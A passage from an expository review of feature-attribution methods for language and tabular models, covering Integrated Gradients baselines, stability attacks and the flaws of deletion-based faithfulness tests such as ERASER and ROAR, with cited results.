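No word is 1% of the way from "good" to "bad". The model represents both as lists of numbers, so there are plenty of vectors in between, but they correspond to no token. A gradient describes what happens when an embedding moves a very short distance, to a point that no real text can produce. To estimate the effect of replacing a word with embedding $e$ by one with embedding $e'$, we can extend the gradient in a straight line:

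$$f(x_{e \to e'}) \approx f(x) + g \cdot (e' - e)$$

Using the gradient to estimate how a change in input affects the output is exact for a linear model and usually accurate for a small change, such as a 1% rise in income. In a text model, the embedding of the nearest other word may be much further away, and the gradient can change a lot over that distance.

Integrated Gradients computes gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, and the points on that path generally don't match the embeddings of real words. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured the average distance from points on the path to the nearest real embedding. On sentences from film reviews, it was 0.30 for BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once, 0.34 for its smaller version DistilBERT, and 0.67 for a related model, RoBERTa. The models never trained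 on inputs like these, so their gradients there may reveal little about how they handle real text. All the words also change together, so halfway along the path every word's embedding is midway between its original value and the baseline.

Categorical columns in tables share part of this problem. A model often receives housing status as several columns of zeros and ones, one for each category, and values between zero and one have no meaning. The analyst also has to combine the scores of those columns into one score for housing. But the analyst can try every value of a column with five categories. With a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens, trying every alternative at one position takes a lot of computation, and trying every combination at several positions is infeasible.

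An input can also be unrealistic even when each of its values is valid. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) points this out for genetic data, where a path can use only valid values and still pass through combinations that no person in the data has. Similarly, a sentence can consist of real words and make no sense.

### Which baseline means "no information"?

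The average row was an obvious baseline for the loan applicant, but text has several candidate baselines, and people disagree about which one is neutral.

Sundararajan and colleagues support using an all-zero embedding as the baseline by observing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a word with no importance. They also recommend checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero, because the scores explain only the difference between that output and the output for the actual text. But *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports no clear pattern in the Integrated Gradients scores for one example and suggests that a zero baseline may not suit word embeddings.

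The padding token is filler that brings short texts up to a common length. Enguehard argues that because models aren't trained to treat it as a missing word, its embedding could happen to be close to a real word's. BERT and similar models also have a mask token, which stands for a hidden word that the model is trained to predict, so it comes closer to meaning "some word was here". *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) compared a model's output on texts made up entirely of mask tokens or entirely of padding tokens. At 100 tokens the output was 0.07 for the mask and 1.12 for padding, though for a single token both gave about 1.4.

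Bastings and colleagues also list the average embedding and the unknown token, which stands for strings outside the vocabulary. The unknown token isn't obviously neutral either, since it may signal a rare word. Models that generate text from left to right usually have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that zero and padding embeddings are out-of-distribution for such models, meaning unlike anything they trained on, and uses a model trained with masks instead. For one of its methods, *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) replaced every token with token number 0, which can differ from one vocabulary to another.

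The baseline can change the results a great deal. Enguehard measured comprehensiveness, which is how much the model's confidence falls after removing the top-ranked tokens. A larger fall is better. The results below are for sentences from film reviews, with the top 20% of tokens removed.

| Method | Baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
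| Integrated Gradients | mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| Discretized | mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| Sequential | padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| Sequential | mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

For plain Integrated Gradients, switching the baseline from padding to the mask raised the score by 47% to 78%. But Aghababaei and colleagues found that the mask did worst on comprehensiveness for their RoBERTa-based agency model, and they chose the zero vector. The differences between baselines were small, though the mask's disadvantage was statistically significant. The models and tasks differed, and part of the conflict may come from what each test puts in place of the words it removes.

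### Keeping the path near real words

The other two methods in the table change the path. Sanyal and Ren's Discretized Integrated Gradients replaces the straight line with a series of points close to real words. Starting from the original word, it picks a suitable next stop from the nearest words in the vocabulary. It then adjusts any dimension of that stop's embedding that doesn't lie between the original word and the baseline, and repeats this process for about 30 steps. The score is the gradient times the distance moved, summed over the steps.

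The new path came closer to real words, cutting the average distance by about a third for DistilBERT and RoBERTa. With a padding baseline, it beat plain Integrated Gradients and three other methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. People also rated its explanations as better justifications of the prediction, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible.

However, careful selection of the words accounted for only part of the improvement. Sanyal and Ren also tried random stops from the whole vocabulary. On long film reviews, they measured the change in the log-probability of the predicted class after replacing the top words, where lower is better. Plain Integrated Gradients scored −0.45, random stops −0.83 and the best version −0.88, so random stops gave about 90% of the gain. When Enguehard used the mask as the baseline, plain Integrated Gradients outperformed the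 discretized version on all three models in the table, so the choice of baseline seems to have mattered more than the route.

Sinha Roy and Kundu spaced the points more evenly and switched to the mask baseline at the same time. Their version scored 0.389 on comprehensiveness for DistilBERT, against 0.248 for plain Integrated Gradients. But Sanyal and Ren had reported the same 0.248 with a padding baseline. Plain Integrated Gradients with a mask baseline scored 0.445 in Enguehard's experiment with the same kind of model and dataset, so the gain may come from the baseline rather than the spacing.

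They also found that the discretized scores often did not add up to the difference they should explain. The median error was 33% for DistilBERT on short reviews and 110% for BERT on long ones. Sanyal and Ren had reported an average error below 5% for DistilBERT on short reviews, so the two teams may have calculated the error differently.

Enguehard takes another approach. Sequential Integrated Gradients moves one word at a time from the mask to its real embedding and leaves the rest of the text alone, so the context stays intact. Completeness then holds for each word separately. If $x^{(i)}$ is the text with word $i$ masked, the contributions of that word's dimensions add up to

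$$\sum_j \text{SIG}_{ij}(x) = f(x) - f(x^{(i)})$$

The right-hand side requires only two runs of the model and no gradients. If the integral is exact, the method therefore ranks words as masking them one at a time would, and the path makes no difference. The two runs also avoid vectors that match no word, since both ends of the path are inputs that a mask-trained model can process. This equivalence helps explain why the method does well on tests that remove words, because its scores are already the effects of removing single words.

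The drawback is that the scores no longer add up to the words' combined effect. In the invented "not bad" example, if masking a word had the same effect as removing it, "not" would score 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and "bad" would score 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. These scores add up to 0.9, but the output with both words is only 0.2 higher than with neither.

The method has also not outperformed plain Integrated Gradients in every test. Aghababaei and colleagues, who used a zero baseline, found that it improved only comprehensiveness, and only on texts of up to ten tokens. It took 4.7 seconds per short text, compared with 0.45 for plain Integrated Gradients. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) tested it on models that generate text and found that it scored lower than plain Integrated Gradients on two of three tasks.

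### Do similar texts get similar explanations?

A stability test changes an input slightly and checks whether the explanation changes much. A tester can raise the loan applicant's income by 1% and compare the scores column by column. In the linear example, income would go from 1.5 to 1.515 and its contribution from 3.00 to 3.03, so the tester knows how much the explanation should change.

For text, the tester has to decide what counts as similar. Zaman and Belinkov used translations. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, used swaps of single words and looked for the worst case. They defined the robustness of an explanation method $A$ on a text $s$ as

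$$r(s) = 1 - \max_{\tilde{s}} d\big(A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two sets of scores and $\tilde{s}$ ranges over similar texts that get the same prediction.

Ivankay and colleagues' attack first finds the words whose removal most alters the explanation. For each word, it tries up to 15 synonyms of the same part of speech and keeps the one that changes the explanation most without changing the predicted class. It stops after replacing a set share of the words, at most 40%. They ran it on five datasets and six kinds of model, with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and attention weights as explanations.

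In one film review, the synonym attack replaced "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage". The model remained 99% confident that the review was positive, but the correlation between the Integrated Gradients scores before and after the attack fell below 0.2. In a news story, confidence fell only from 99% to 97%, and the correlation was again below 0.2. The attack lowered correlations for every dataset, model and explanation method tested, and it lowered them more than random synonyms did. The choice of synonym mattered more than the choice of which word to replace.

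Some of these swaps were not small changes in meaning. In the news story, the attack replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton". Its most common replacements elsewhere included "whopping" for "great" and "goldman" for "reuters". Ivankay and colleagues used a model to score how similar the texts were in meaning, and the scores mostly stayed above 0.7, but a threshold at that level evidently still allows one politician's name to be replaced with another's.

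The measured stability also depends on how the tester compares the explanations. If "excitement" ranks first before the swap and its replacement, "arousal", ranks first after it, a comparison of word lists would count a lost feature even though nothing important had changed. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) therefore pairs each word with its replacement and gives partial credit for synonyms. *Quantifying True Robustness* (2025) warns that a poor similarity measure can lead to wrong conclusions about a method's stability. Ivankay and colleagues allowed only swaps, which kept the texts the same length.

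### Is a changed explanation wrong?

Ivankay and colleagues conclude that the explanations lack faithfulness, because similar inputs with the same prediction received very different explanations. This assumes that the model reached its prediction in the same way both times, which may not be true. A classifier trained on many reviews containing "excitement" and few containing "wattage" could rely on other words after the swap and still make the same prediction with 99% confidence, in which case a faithful explanation would have to change.

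This can happen without any text, for example when a model outputs the minimum of two numbers, again with a baseline of (0, 0). The inputs (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1) are almost identical and both give an output of 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller number, so the credit moves from the first feature to the second, while Shapley values split it equally both times. Integrated Gradients would fail a stability test and Shapley values would pass, although both methods are correct by their own definitions.

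Text offers many chances for this kind of switch because it is redundant. A favourable review may praise a film in five different ways, any of which would be enough for the prediction. Zafar and colleagues suggest this redundancy as one reason why explanations differed between two classifiers that were identical except for the random starting values of their final layers. The classifiers agreed on the vast majority of predictions, but the top quarter of tokens from Integrated Gradients overlapped by only 0.56 on average, compared with about 0.14 for random rankings. The two models may have relied on different words of praise, or the explanation method may have been unreliable. To find out which, a tester would need separate evidence of the words each model used.

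Adding noise to the embeddings avoids having to choose synonyms, and *Noiser* uses this method to produce the scores themselves. For each token, Ghasemi Madani and colleagues search for the largest amount of random noise they can add to its embedding without changing the model's predicted next token. They then add the smallest of these amounts to each token's embedding in turn and score the token by how much the probability of the original prediction falls. They repeat the procedure with ten random noise vectors.

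They compared this method with nine others on three tasks, using six language models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. They measured faithfulness on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means no better than random scores.

| Task | *Noiser* | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a factual statement | 1.81 | 0.59 (gradient times input) |
| Finding a related word across a distracting sentence | 5.07 | 3.01 (removing parts of the input) |
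| Continuing a biography | 5.58 | 3.67 (removing parts of the input) |

The method's lead is large, but the test may favour it. To measure faithfulness, Ghasemi Madani and colleagues randomly blanked out parts of each token's embedding in proportion to the token's score. Both this blanking and the method's noise partially corrupt embeddings, so a method that scores tokens by their sensitivity to noise could be expected to do well on this test. The amount of noise also mattered. In a separate comparison, noise scaled to a standard length averaged 1.72, and unscaled noise averaged 1.09.

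The limit on the noise guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, although Ghasemi Madani and colleagues present it as a way to keep inputs similar to the model's training data. The noisy embedding still matches no word, and a model can make the same prediction on an input quite unlike anything in its training data.

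## What goes wrong when a test deletes words?

Most automatic tests of faithfulness are deletion tests, which can be run without knowing the correct scores. But deleting words from a review creates a new input, often unlike anything in the training data, and the result depends on what the tester puts in the gaps.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, gave deletion tests their standard form. Let $f(x)$ be the model's confidence in the class it predicts for a text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation ranks highest. The benchmark uses two scores:

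$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Here $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words, and $f(r)$ is the model's confidence when it gets only those words. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, which means the prediction depended on the words, and low sufficiency, which means the words were nearly enough by themselves. Either score can be negative if removing words makes the model more confident.

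An explanation that scores every token needs a cut-off, so DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also report results for random scores. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random scores. On a task about pairs of sentences, the tokens with the most attention had a sufficiency of 0.583, which is worse than the 0.487 for random tokens. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. This may be partly because LIME also gets its scores by removing words and observing the output.

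DeYoung and colleagues said it was an open question how to measure faithfulness, and they did not claim that their scores were the best available. But Sarpong and Commey still listed those scores among the main tests of faithfulness in 2026.

The formulas do not specify what "without those words" means. Suppose a model rates a review as positive with a confidence of 0.80, and an explanation ranks "superb" as the most important word. If the tester deletes the word and closes the gap, confidence falls to 0.35, and comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. If the tester replaces the word with a mask token, confidence falls only to 0.55, and comprehensiveness is 0.25, even though the model and the explanation are the same.

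The replacement rule can also determine which of two explanations does better. A second explanation that ranks "moving" first might score 0.30 under both rules. It would do worse than the first explanation if the tester deletes words, but better if the tester masks them.

Researchers still don't agree on how to replace deleted words. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the top tokens with whitespace. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which tests explanations of a model that detects dementia from transcripts, masks the top tokens and then restores them to see whether the prediction recovers. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, call the choice of replacement method unresolved. They also warn that changing the number or position of the tokens can affect an explanation directly, apart from its effect on the prediction.

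### Why a fall in confidence is hard to interpret

Deleting "superb" might leave "The acting was and the ending moved me." The model's confidence may fall because the praise is gone, or because its training data contained few sentences like this. Many researchers have objected that nobody can tell these two causes apart in a deletion test.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a stronger argument. They argue that if a trained model's confidence falls when a tester replaces a word, the replacement undoubtedly caused the fall. Training on incomplete sentences might have changed the model's response, but it would also have produced a different model.

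Hase and colleagues argue that someone who hears that "superb" mattered expects this to reflect what the model learned from its training data. But the data alone don't determine how a model responds to inputs unlike any in that data. The response also depends on the random numbers the model started from, the order of the training examples, and the settings its developer chose. Hase and colleagues use Jacovi and Goldberg's term "socially misaligned" for explanations that reflect these factors when people expect them to reflect what the model learned.

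One example is a version of BERT trained on a sentiment dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain how it classifies "superb", the tester replaces the word with a mask token, which is then the entire input. BERT's original training included mask tokens, but the sentiment dictionary doesn't, so the classifier never learned what sentiment to assign to one.

Suppose two models are trained identically except for the random seed. Both score "superb" at 0.95, but the first scores a lone mask at 0.30 and the second scores it at 0.70. The comprehensiveness of "superb" is then 0.65 in the first model and 0.25 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

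The criticism of masking words seems sound for most uses, because a person who asks why a model classified a review as positive is rarely asking about masks. But a model's response to a mask is still a real property of that model, however it came about, so a faithfulness test should count it when the question is how the model handles masked text.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how much the scores can depend on a model's treatment of cut texts. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was whole, had lost its top-ranked words, or consisted only of those words. The system passed whole texts to the original model. It set its confidence in the predicted class to 0 if the detector found that the top-ranked words were missing, and to 1 if the detector found only those words.

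On film reviews, with attention weights as the explanation and the top 10% of tokens removed, the trick raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89. The explanations and the system's accuracy on real reviews did not change. When the explanation was randomly chosen words, comprehensiveness rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the trick.

Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels $f(x)$ and leaves $f(r) - f(x \setminus r)$, which cannot exceed 1. Hsia and colleagues used a detector for cut texts to reach that maximum, to two decimal places, with LIME on a set of yes/no questions. An honest developer would not build such a system. But the detector recognised cut texts easily, so an ordinary model can also learn to treat them differently from whole ones, and a high score alone can't rule this out.

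### Five replacement rules

If some rules produce stranger inputs than others, testers could at least choose the least strange. Hase and colleagues compared five:

| Rule | What the model receives in place of a removed token |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | The token keeps its place, but no other token can draw information from it |
| Mask token | The token that BERT learned to read as a hidden word |
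| Slice out | Nothing, so the text gets shorter and later tokens move up |
| Zero vector | An embedding made up of zeros |
| Marginalise | Likely words from a language model, averaged over several attempts |

They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI, where the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2, where it classifies the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Since every rule removed the same number of tokens, they took a larger loss of accuracy as a sign that the rule made the text less like what the model was trained on.

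Of the rules for deleting words, the attention mask and the mask token did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.6 points for BERT and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. The zero vector was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT on film reviews. This also matters for Integrated Gradients, because a baseline of zeros replaces every word with that vector. Hase and colleagues used mask tokens as the baseline instead.

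Marginalising did worst, often by more than 10 points, which is surprising because it is the only rule that fills gaps with real words. The experiment's design may be part of the reason. For the other four rules, Hase and colleagues removed tokens in ten different random ways and took the majority prediction. Marginalising is over ten times slower, so they removed tokens only once per text. When each attempt removes 80% of the tokens, about 89% of the text's tokens still appear in at least one of ten attempts, so the other rules had a large advantage.

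Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how strange a text is. A language model that fills the gap in "The acting was ___" with "terrible" produces a normal sentence, but it points to the wrong answer.

### Training the model on incomplete texts

Hase and colleagues' main remedy, which they call counterfactual training, changes the model's training instead of the test. For every text in a batch, they add a copy that has the same correct label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. The model has then already seen many texts with gaps when a tester removes words.

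This worked much better than picking a good replacement rule. With BERT on SNLI, accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the four replacement rules almost disappeared. The largest reported difference was 2.2 points, between the attention mask and the zero vector with 80% of tokens removed.

Retraining reduced accuracy on complete texts only slightly, by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. The largest drop was 1.5 points, on questions about the results of clinical trials, while accuracy on a fact-checking task rose very slightly.

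Giving an incomplete text its original label can look like a mistake. If "not" is removed from "The acting was not bad", the remaining words suggest the opposite verdict. Hase and colleagues answer that the model can detect the gap and should learn to make the best guess from what is left. This answer works for masked tokens but is weaker for sliced-out tokens, which leave no visible gap.

The training also covers only random removals, whereas a test removes the words that an explanation selects. Training on real explanations would take up to 1,000 times as many runs of the model. In a few early trials, this training sometimes produced scores close to those of ordinary models, so Hase and colleagues doubted that it had prepared the models for the test as well as random removal had.

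Many models that people want to explain have had no such training, so they don't meet the condition that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets for a valid test. An auditor has to test the finished model rather than a retrained copy, because the copy may have learned something different. Other fixes have similar problems.

### What random search did to the scores

Hase and colleagues then tested explanation methods on five datasets, using models trained in both ways. One method, random search, picks many random sets of tokens of the permitted size, runs the model on each and keeps the set that scores best on the test.

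The table compares it with LIME. Scores are in percentage points, lower is better for sufficiency, and higher is better for comprehensiveness.

| Dataset | Training | Sufficiency, LIME | Sufficiency, random search | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Comprehensiveness, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | ordinary | 20.0 | −1.5 | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| SNLI | with gaps | 27.1 | 15.4 | 75.3 | 84.6 |
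| BoolQ | ordinary | 2.2 | −0.6 | 52.0 | 55.8 |
| BoolQ | with gaps | −1.6 | −2.5 | 36.3 | 31.6 |
| Evidence Inference | ordinary | −16.1 | −17.1 | 47.6 | 42.8 |
| Evidence Inference | with gaps | −14.9 | −12.7 | 34.0 | 26.5 |
| FEVER | ordinary | −0.2 | −1.5 | 33.9 | 32.5 |
| FEVER | with gaps | 0.4 | −1.2 | 22.1 | 18.8 |
| MultiRC | ordinary | −5.2 | −7.4 | 39.8 | 35.3 |
| MultiRC | with gaps | −5.9 | −6.0 | 28.6 | 22.2 |

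Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of the 10 comparisons. The margin was 21.5 points for the ordinary SNLI model, but less than 3 points on every other dataset and only 0.07 points in one case. LIME beat random search on comprehensiveness in 7 of the 10.

Random search also had a larger computing budget, with about 1,000 model runs for each of four explanation lengths, while LIME had about 1,000 for all four together. When Hase and colleagues cut random search to 250 runs per length, it still beat LIME on sufficiency in 7 of 10 comparisons on the same five datasets.

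Only one method consistently beat random search. It starts from ten random sets of tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens in and out, keeping each swap that improves the score. On sentences short enough to try every possible set, it came within 0.01 points of the best possible scores, while LIME fell about 3 to 4 points short. This makes it a better explanation method if the test measures what people want, but otherwise it is only better at exploiting the test's flaws.

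*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* raised this worry using the example of a model that decides whether a list contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest sufficient explanation would return a single 8, because the model gives the same answer when it sees only that digit. But the model counts every 8 and every 1 before it decides. Hase and colleagues reply that the search's goal is at fault, and that a better definition of "used by the model" would give a better explanation. This is a fair defense of the search method, but they still concede that sufficiency can reward an explanation that leaves out most of what the model used.

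Training with gaps lowered comprehensiveness for both methods in the table on all five datasets, by as much as 24 points for random search on BoolQ. Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are too easy to get with ordinary models, because it takes little to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 on strange inputs.

The scores may have fallen partly because the new training teaches a model to give the right label from whatever words remain. Removing the top words should then affect its predictions less, even if the old scores contained no error. On SNLI, however, the comprehensiveness of Integrated Gradients improved from 34 to 43 points. These changes are large enough to show that the scores depend heavily on whether the model was trained on incomplete texts, but we can't tell from them how much of an ordinary model's score is spurious.

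### When random scores do just as well

Real users also give models complete texts that differ from the training data. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT on one set of reviews, then ran deletion tests on reviews from the same source and from two others. They adjusted both scores for the model's response to an input of all zeros, and reversed the sufficiency score so that higher is better for both.

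Explanations often scored better on unfamiliar data, although the researchers had expected them to get worse. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, DeepLift's comprehensiveness was 0.16 on other Yelp reviews and 0.21 and 0.23 on two sets of film reviews. The scores for randomly chosen words rose too, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLift was 0.04 better than random on all three datasets. Its scores rose because removing words, whichever they were, affected the model's predictions more on the film reviews, not because its explanations were more faithful.

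The same subtraction can reveal a decline that barely shows in the raw scores. The strongest method in the study multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. For a model trained on long film reviews, it scored 0.48 on similar reviews and 0.46 on single sentences from another collection. But random scores rose from 0.16 to 0.27, so the method's lead over them shrank from 0.32 to 0.19.

Random scores sometimes beat real methods. When a model was trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of groceries, random scores reached a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for attention weights. Random scores also beat DeepLift, 0.20 to 0.15, when a model was both trained and tested on grocery reviews.

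Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method on new data only if it beats random scores, and the wider the margin the better. The comparison takes little compute and controls for the damage that deleting any word does, but not for damage that depends on which word is deleted. Deleting a verb may damage a sentence more than deleting an adjective, so a method that always ranked verbs first could beat random scores without reflecting anything specific about the prediction.

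### Tables have no blank value either

Most tabular models expect a number in every position, so a test can't simply remove a column. Some tables do contain missing values, and a model trained on them can process a blank. But a blank may itself be evidence. For example, applicants who leave their income off a form could be worse risks than average, and the model may have learned this.

Testers therefore fill in another value, often the column's average. This works for the lender's linear score, but it can produce nonsense when two columns are related. If an applicant has worked for 41 years and a tester replaces her age with the average, 38, the model scores someone who started work before she was born. People would notice the problem only if they looked at both columns together, whereas a reader sees at once that "The acting was not" is incomplete.

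Another common method shuffles a column, so that each row gets its value from some other row, and measures how much the model's error grows. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that if the data has columns for gender and pregnancy, the model would then have to make predictions for pregnant men about as often as for pregnant women. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) gives two more examples, patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure and people who live in both Idaho and Los Angeles County.

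Hooker and Mentch measured the harm in simulated data where they knew the correct importance of each of ten columns. When all the columns were unrelated, random forests (averages of many decision trees), neural networks and linear models all ranked them correctly. When two columns had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked those two above three others that had the same weight, and often above a column with a weight 20% higher. The linear models still ranked the columns correctly.

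Shuffling had moved many rows into regions with almost no training data. A forest's prediction there is an average of training rows from quite different regions. Neural networks increasingly disagreed with one another as the rows moved away from the data. Hase and colleagues describe much the same problem for text, where chance differences in training determine a model's output when it has no data to learn from.

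Attribution methods for single predictions have this weakness too. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn that KernelSHAP assumes independent features and can give very wrong explanations when features are dependent, even if the model is linear.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, report an extreme case from a table of Boston house values. Their regression model, which included interactions between pairs of columns, predicted a value of 6.0 for one house, against an average of 22.5. SHAP gave the tax column a score of 448 for this prediction. One of the altered rows used to compute that score had a predicted value of about −1,000. The effects were generally much smaller for a neural network and a random forest on the same table, so their size depends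 on the model as well as the data.

People can exploit impossible rows just as Hsia and colleagues exploited texts with words deleted. Mase and colleagues cite an attack on LIME and SHAP in which a model makes unfair decisions about real people but behaves fairly on the artificial rows, so the explanations make the model look fair.

### What is easier with columns

A tester can avoid many impossible rows by predicting a column from the others. One method estimates a person's age from columns such as employment and income, then adds a prediction error taken from another row. Borgonovo and colleagues found that, with two strongly correlated columns, some of the resulting rows still fell outside the range of the data. They eliminated those rows by first converting each column to a normal distribution and converting it back at the end.

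On the Boston data, this reduced the importance of the share of land for large lots, which had ranked first under simple shuffling, from about 220 to 0.72. With a second method from the same paper, it was 54. If the relations between the columns follow a statistical pattern known as a Gaussian copula, both methods produce realistic rows and should agree. The 75-fold difference suggests that this table doesn't follow that pattern.

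Realistic values also change the question. For a linear model that gives column $j$ the weight $\beta_j$, shuffling the column raises the average squared error by about

$$2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)$$

while drawing realistic values raises it by

$$2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j \mid x_{-j})$$

where the second variance is what remains of $x_j$ once the other columns are known. In the lender's score, income has a weight of 2 and a variance of 1, so shuffling gives 8. If income and age were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the remaining variance would be 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the result would be about 1.5. The first number measures how strongly the model reacts to income, and the second how much income adds to what age already reveals. Neither is wrong, but a tester has to decide which one an explanation should match.

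Mase and colleagues avoid artificial rows. Their method, cohort Shapley, compares the average prediction for all the real people in the table with the average for those who resemble the applicant in income, then in income and age, and so on. The user must define "resemble", and the method can give credit to a column the model never used, such as race, if that column is related to others. Mase and colleagues consider crediting unused columns an advantage for studying unfairness, but it is a drawback for faithfulness.

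The same ideas are harder to apply to text than to tables. The counterpart of predicting a column from the others is marginalising, which averages the model's output over likely replacements for a word, but a replacement can change what the rest of the sentence means. Averaging over similar real cases is hardly possible, because few reviews are identical apart from one word.

Retraining a model on a small table is quick. Hooker and Mentch shuffled each of 14 columns in data on hourly bicycle rentals, trained a new random forest each time and compared the errors. Temperature had looked important in the usual test but turned out to matter little, presumably because other columns carried the same information. But each new forest is a different model, so the comparison is better evidence about the data than about any one forest. Retraining takes longer for text. Hase and colleagues needed between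 0.6 and 4.8 hours to train a single BERT model, which is tiny by current standards. Text also has no column to leave out, since "superb" may appear in one review in fifty and in a different place each time.

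## Can retraining or gentler changes repair deletion tests?

A deletion test is unreliable when it gives the model an input unlike anything in its training data. Some researchers have tried to repair the test by training models on incomplete inputs, and others by changing the input more gently. Most of these repairs reduce the problem, but several test a different model from the one the user asked about.

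### Removing features and training again

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test for image classifiers called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester computes an explanation for every image in the training and test sets, replaces the highest-ranked pixels in each image, say the top 30%, with the average colour, and trains a new model from scratch on the altered images. If the ranking is good, the new model should be less accurate than one trained after the same share of pixels was replaced at random.

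Retraining makes a large difference. In one experiment, an image classifier was right on 76.7% of ordinary photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a model trained on such images reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels evidently still held plenty of information, so most of the first model's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar input.

With retraining, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than random rankings. The comparison took a lot of computation because it required training five models on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 models in all.

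Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one the explanations describe. They argue that if removing the chosen pixels lowers its accuracy more than removing random ones, the chosen pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. But Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that an explanation method can score better without revealing anything more about the model.

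A simplified version of their counterexample uses a table with two columns of coin tosses. The correct label always equals the first column, but a badly trained model relies on the second. A faithful explanation therefore ranks the second column as more important. If the tester removes that column and retrains, the new model learns to use the first column and is always right, so the faithful explanation gets the worst possible score. An explanation that always ranks the first column as more important, whatever the model does, gets the best score, because removing that column and retraining brings accuracy down to 50%.

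Song and colleagues also blurred the explanations of real image classifiers. Blurring uses only the scores, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Removing pixels according to blurred scores tends to remove them in patches, which destroys more of a picture than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, retrained models reached 71% accuracy when half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% when the missing half was a single random rectangle. Song and colleagues tested only images, but the same could happen in text, where removing a whole clause may destroy more information than removing the same number of scattered words.

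### When another word carries the same information

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text by replacing tokens with a mask token. They found that redundancy in the text can keep the test from recognizing a faithful explanation. Suppose a review reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." and the model relies on "great". A faithful explanation ranks "great" first, but once it is masked, a retrained model can use "liked" and perform just as well.

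Recursive ROAR masks the top 10% of tokens, trains a new model, and uses that model to rank the tokens again before masking the next 10%. If the new model relies on "liked", a faithful explanation method will rank it near the top, and the next step will mask it. On artificial data with four redundant informative features, Recursive ROAR removed features in the correct order, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

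To get a single score, they plot performance against the share of tokens masked, once for the explanation and once for random masking:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the explanation's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and performance with every token masked}}$$

A score of 0% means the explanation did no better than random masking, and 100% means performance dropped immediately to the level a model reaches with every token masked.

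Madsen and colleagues tested four explanation methods on eight datasets, with a bidirectional LSTM and with RoBERTa. The table gives some of their results in percent. Anemia and Diabetes contain hospital records, IMDB contains long film reviews, SST contains short ones, and SNLI contains sentence pairs. The bAbI tasks are artificial.

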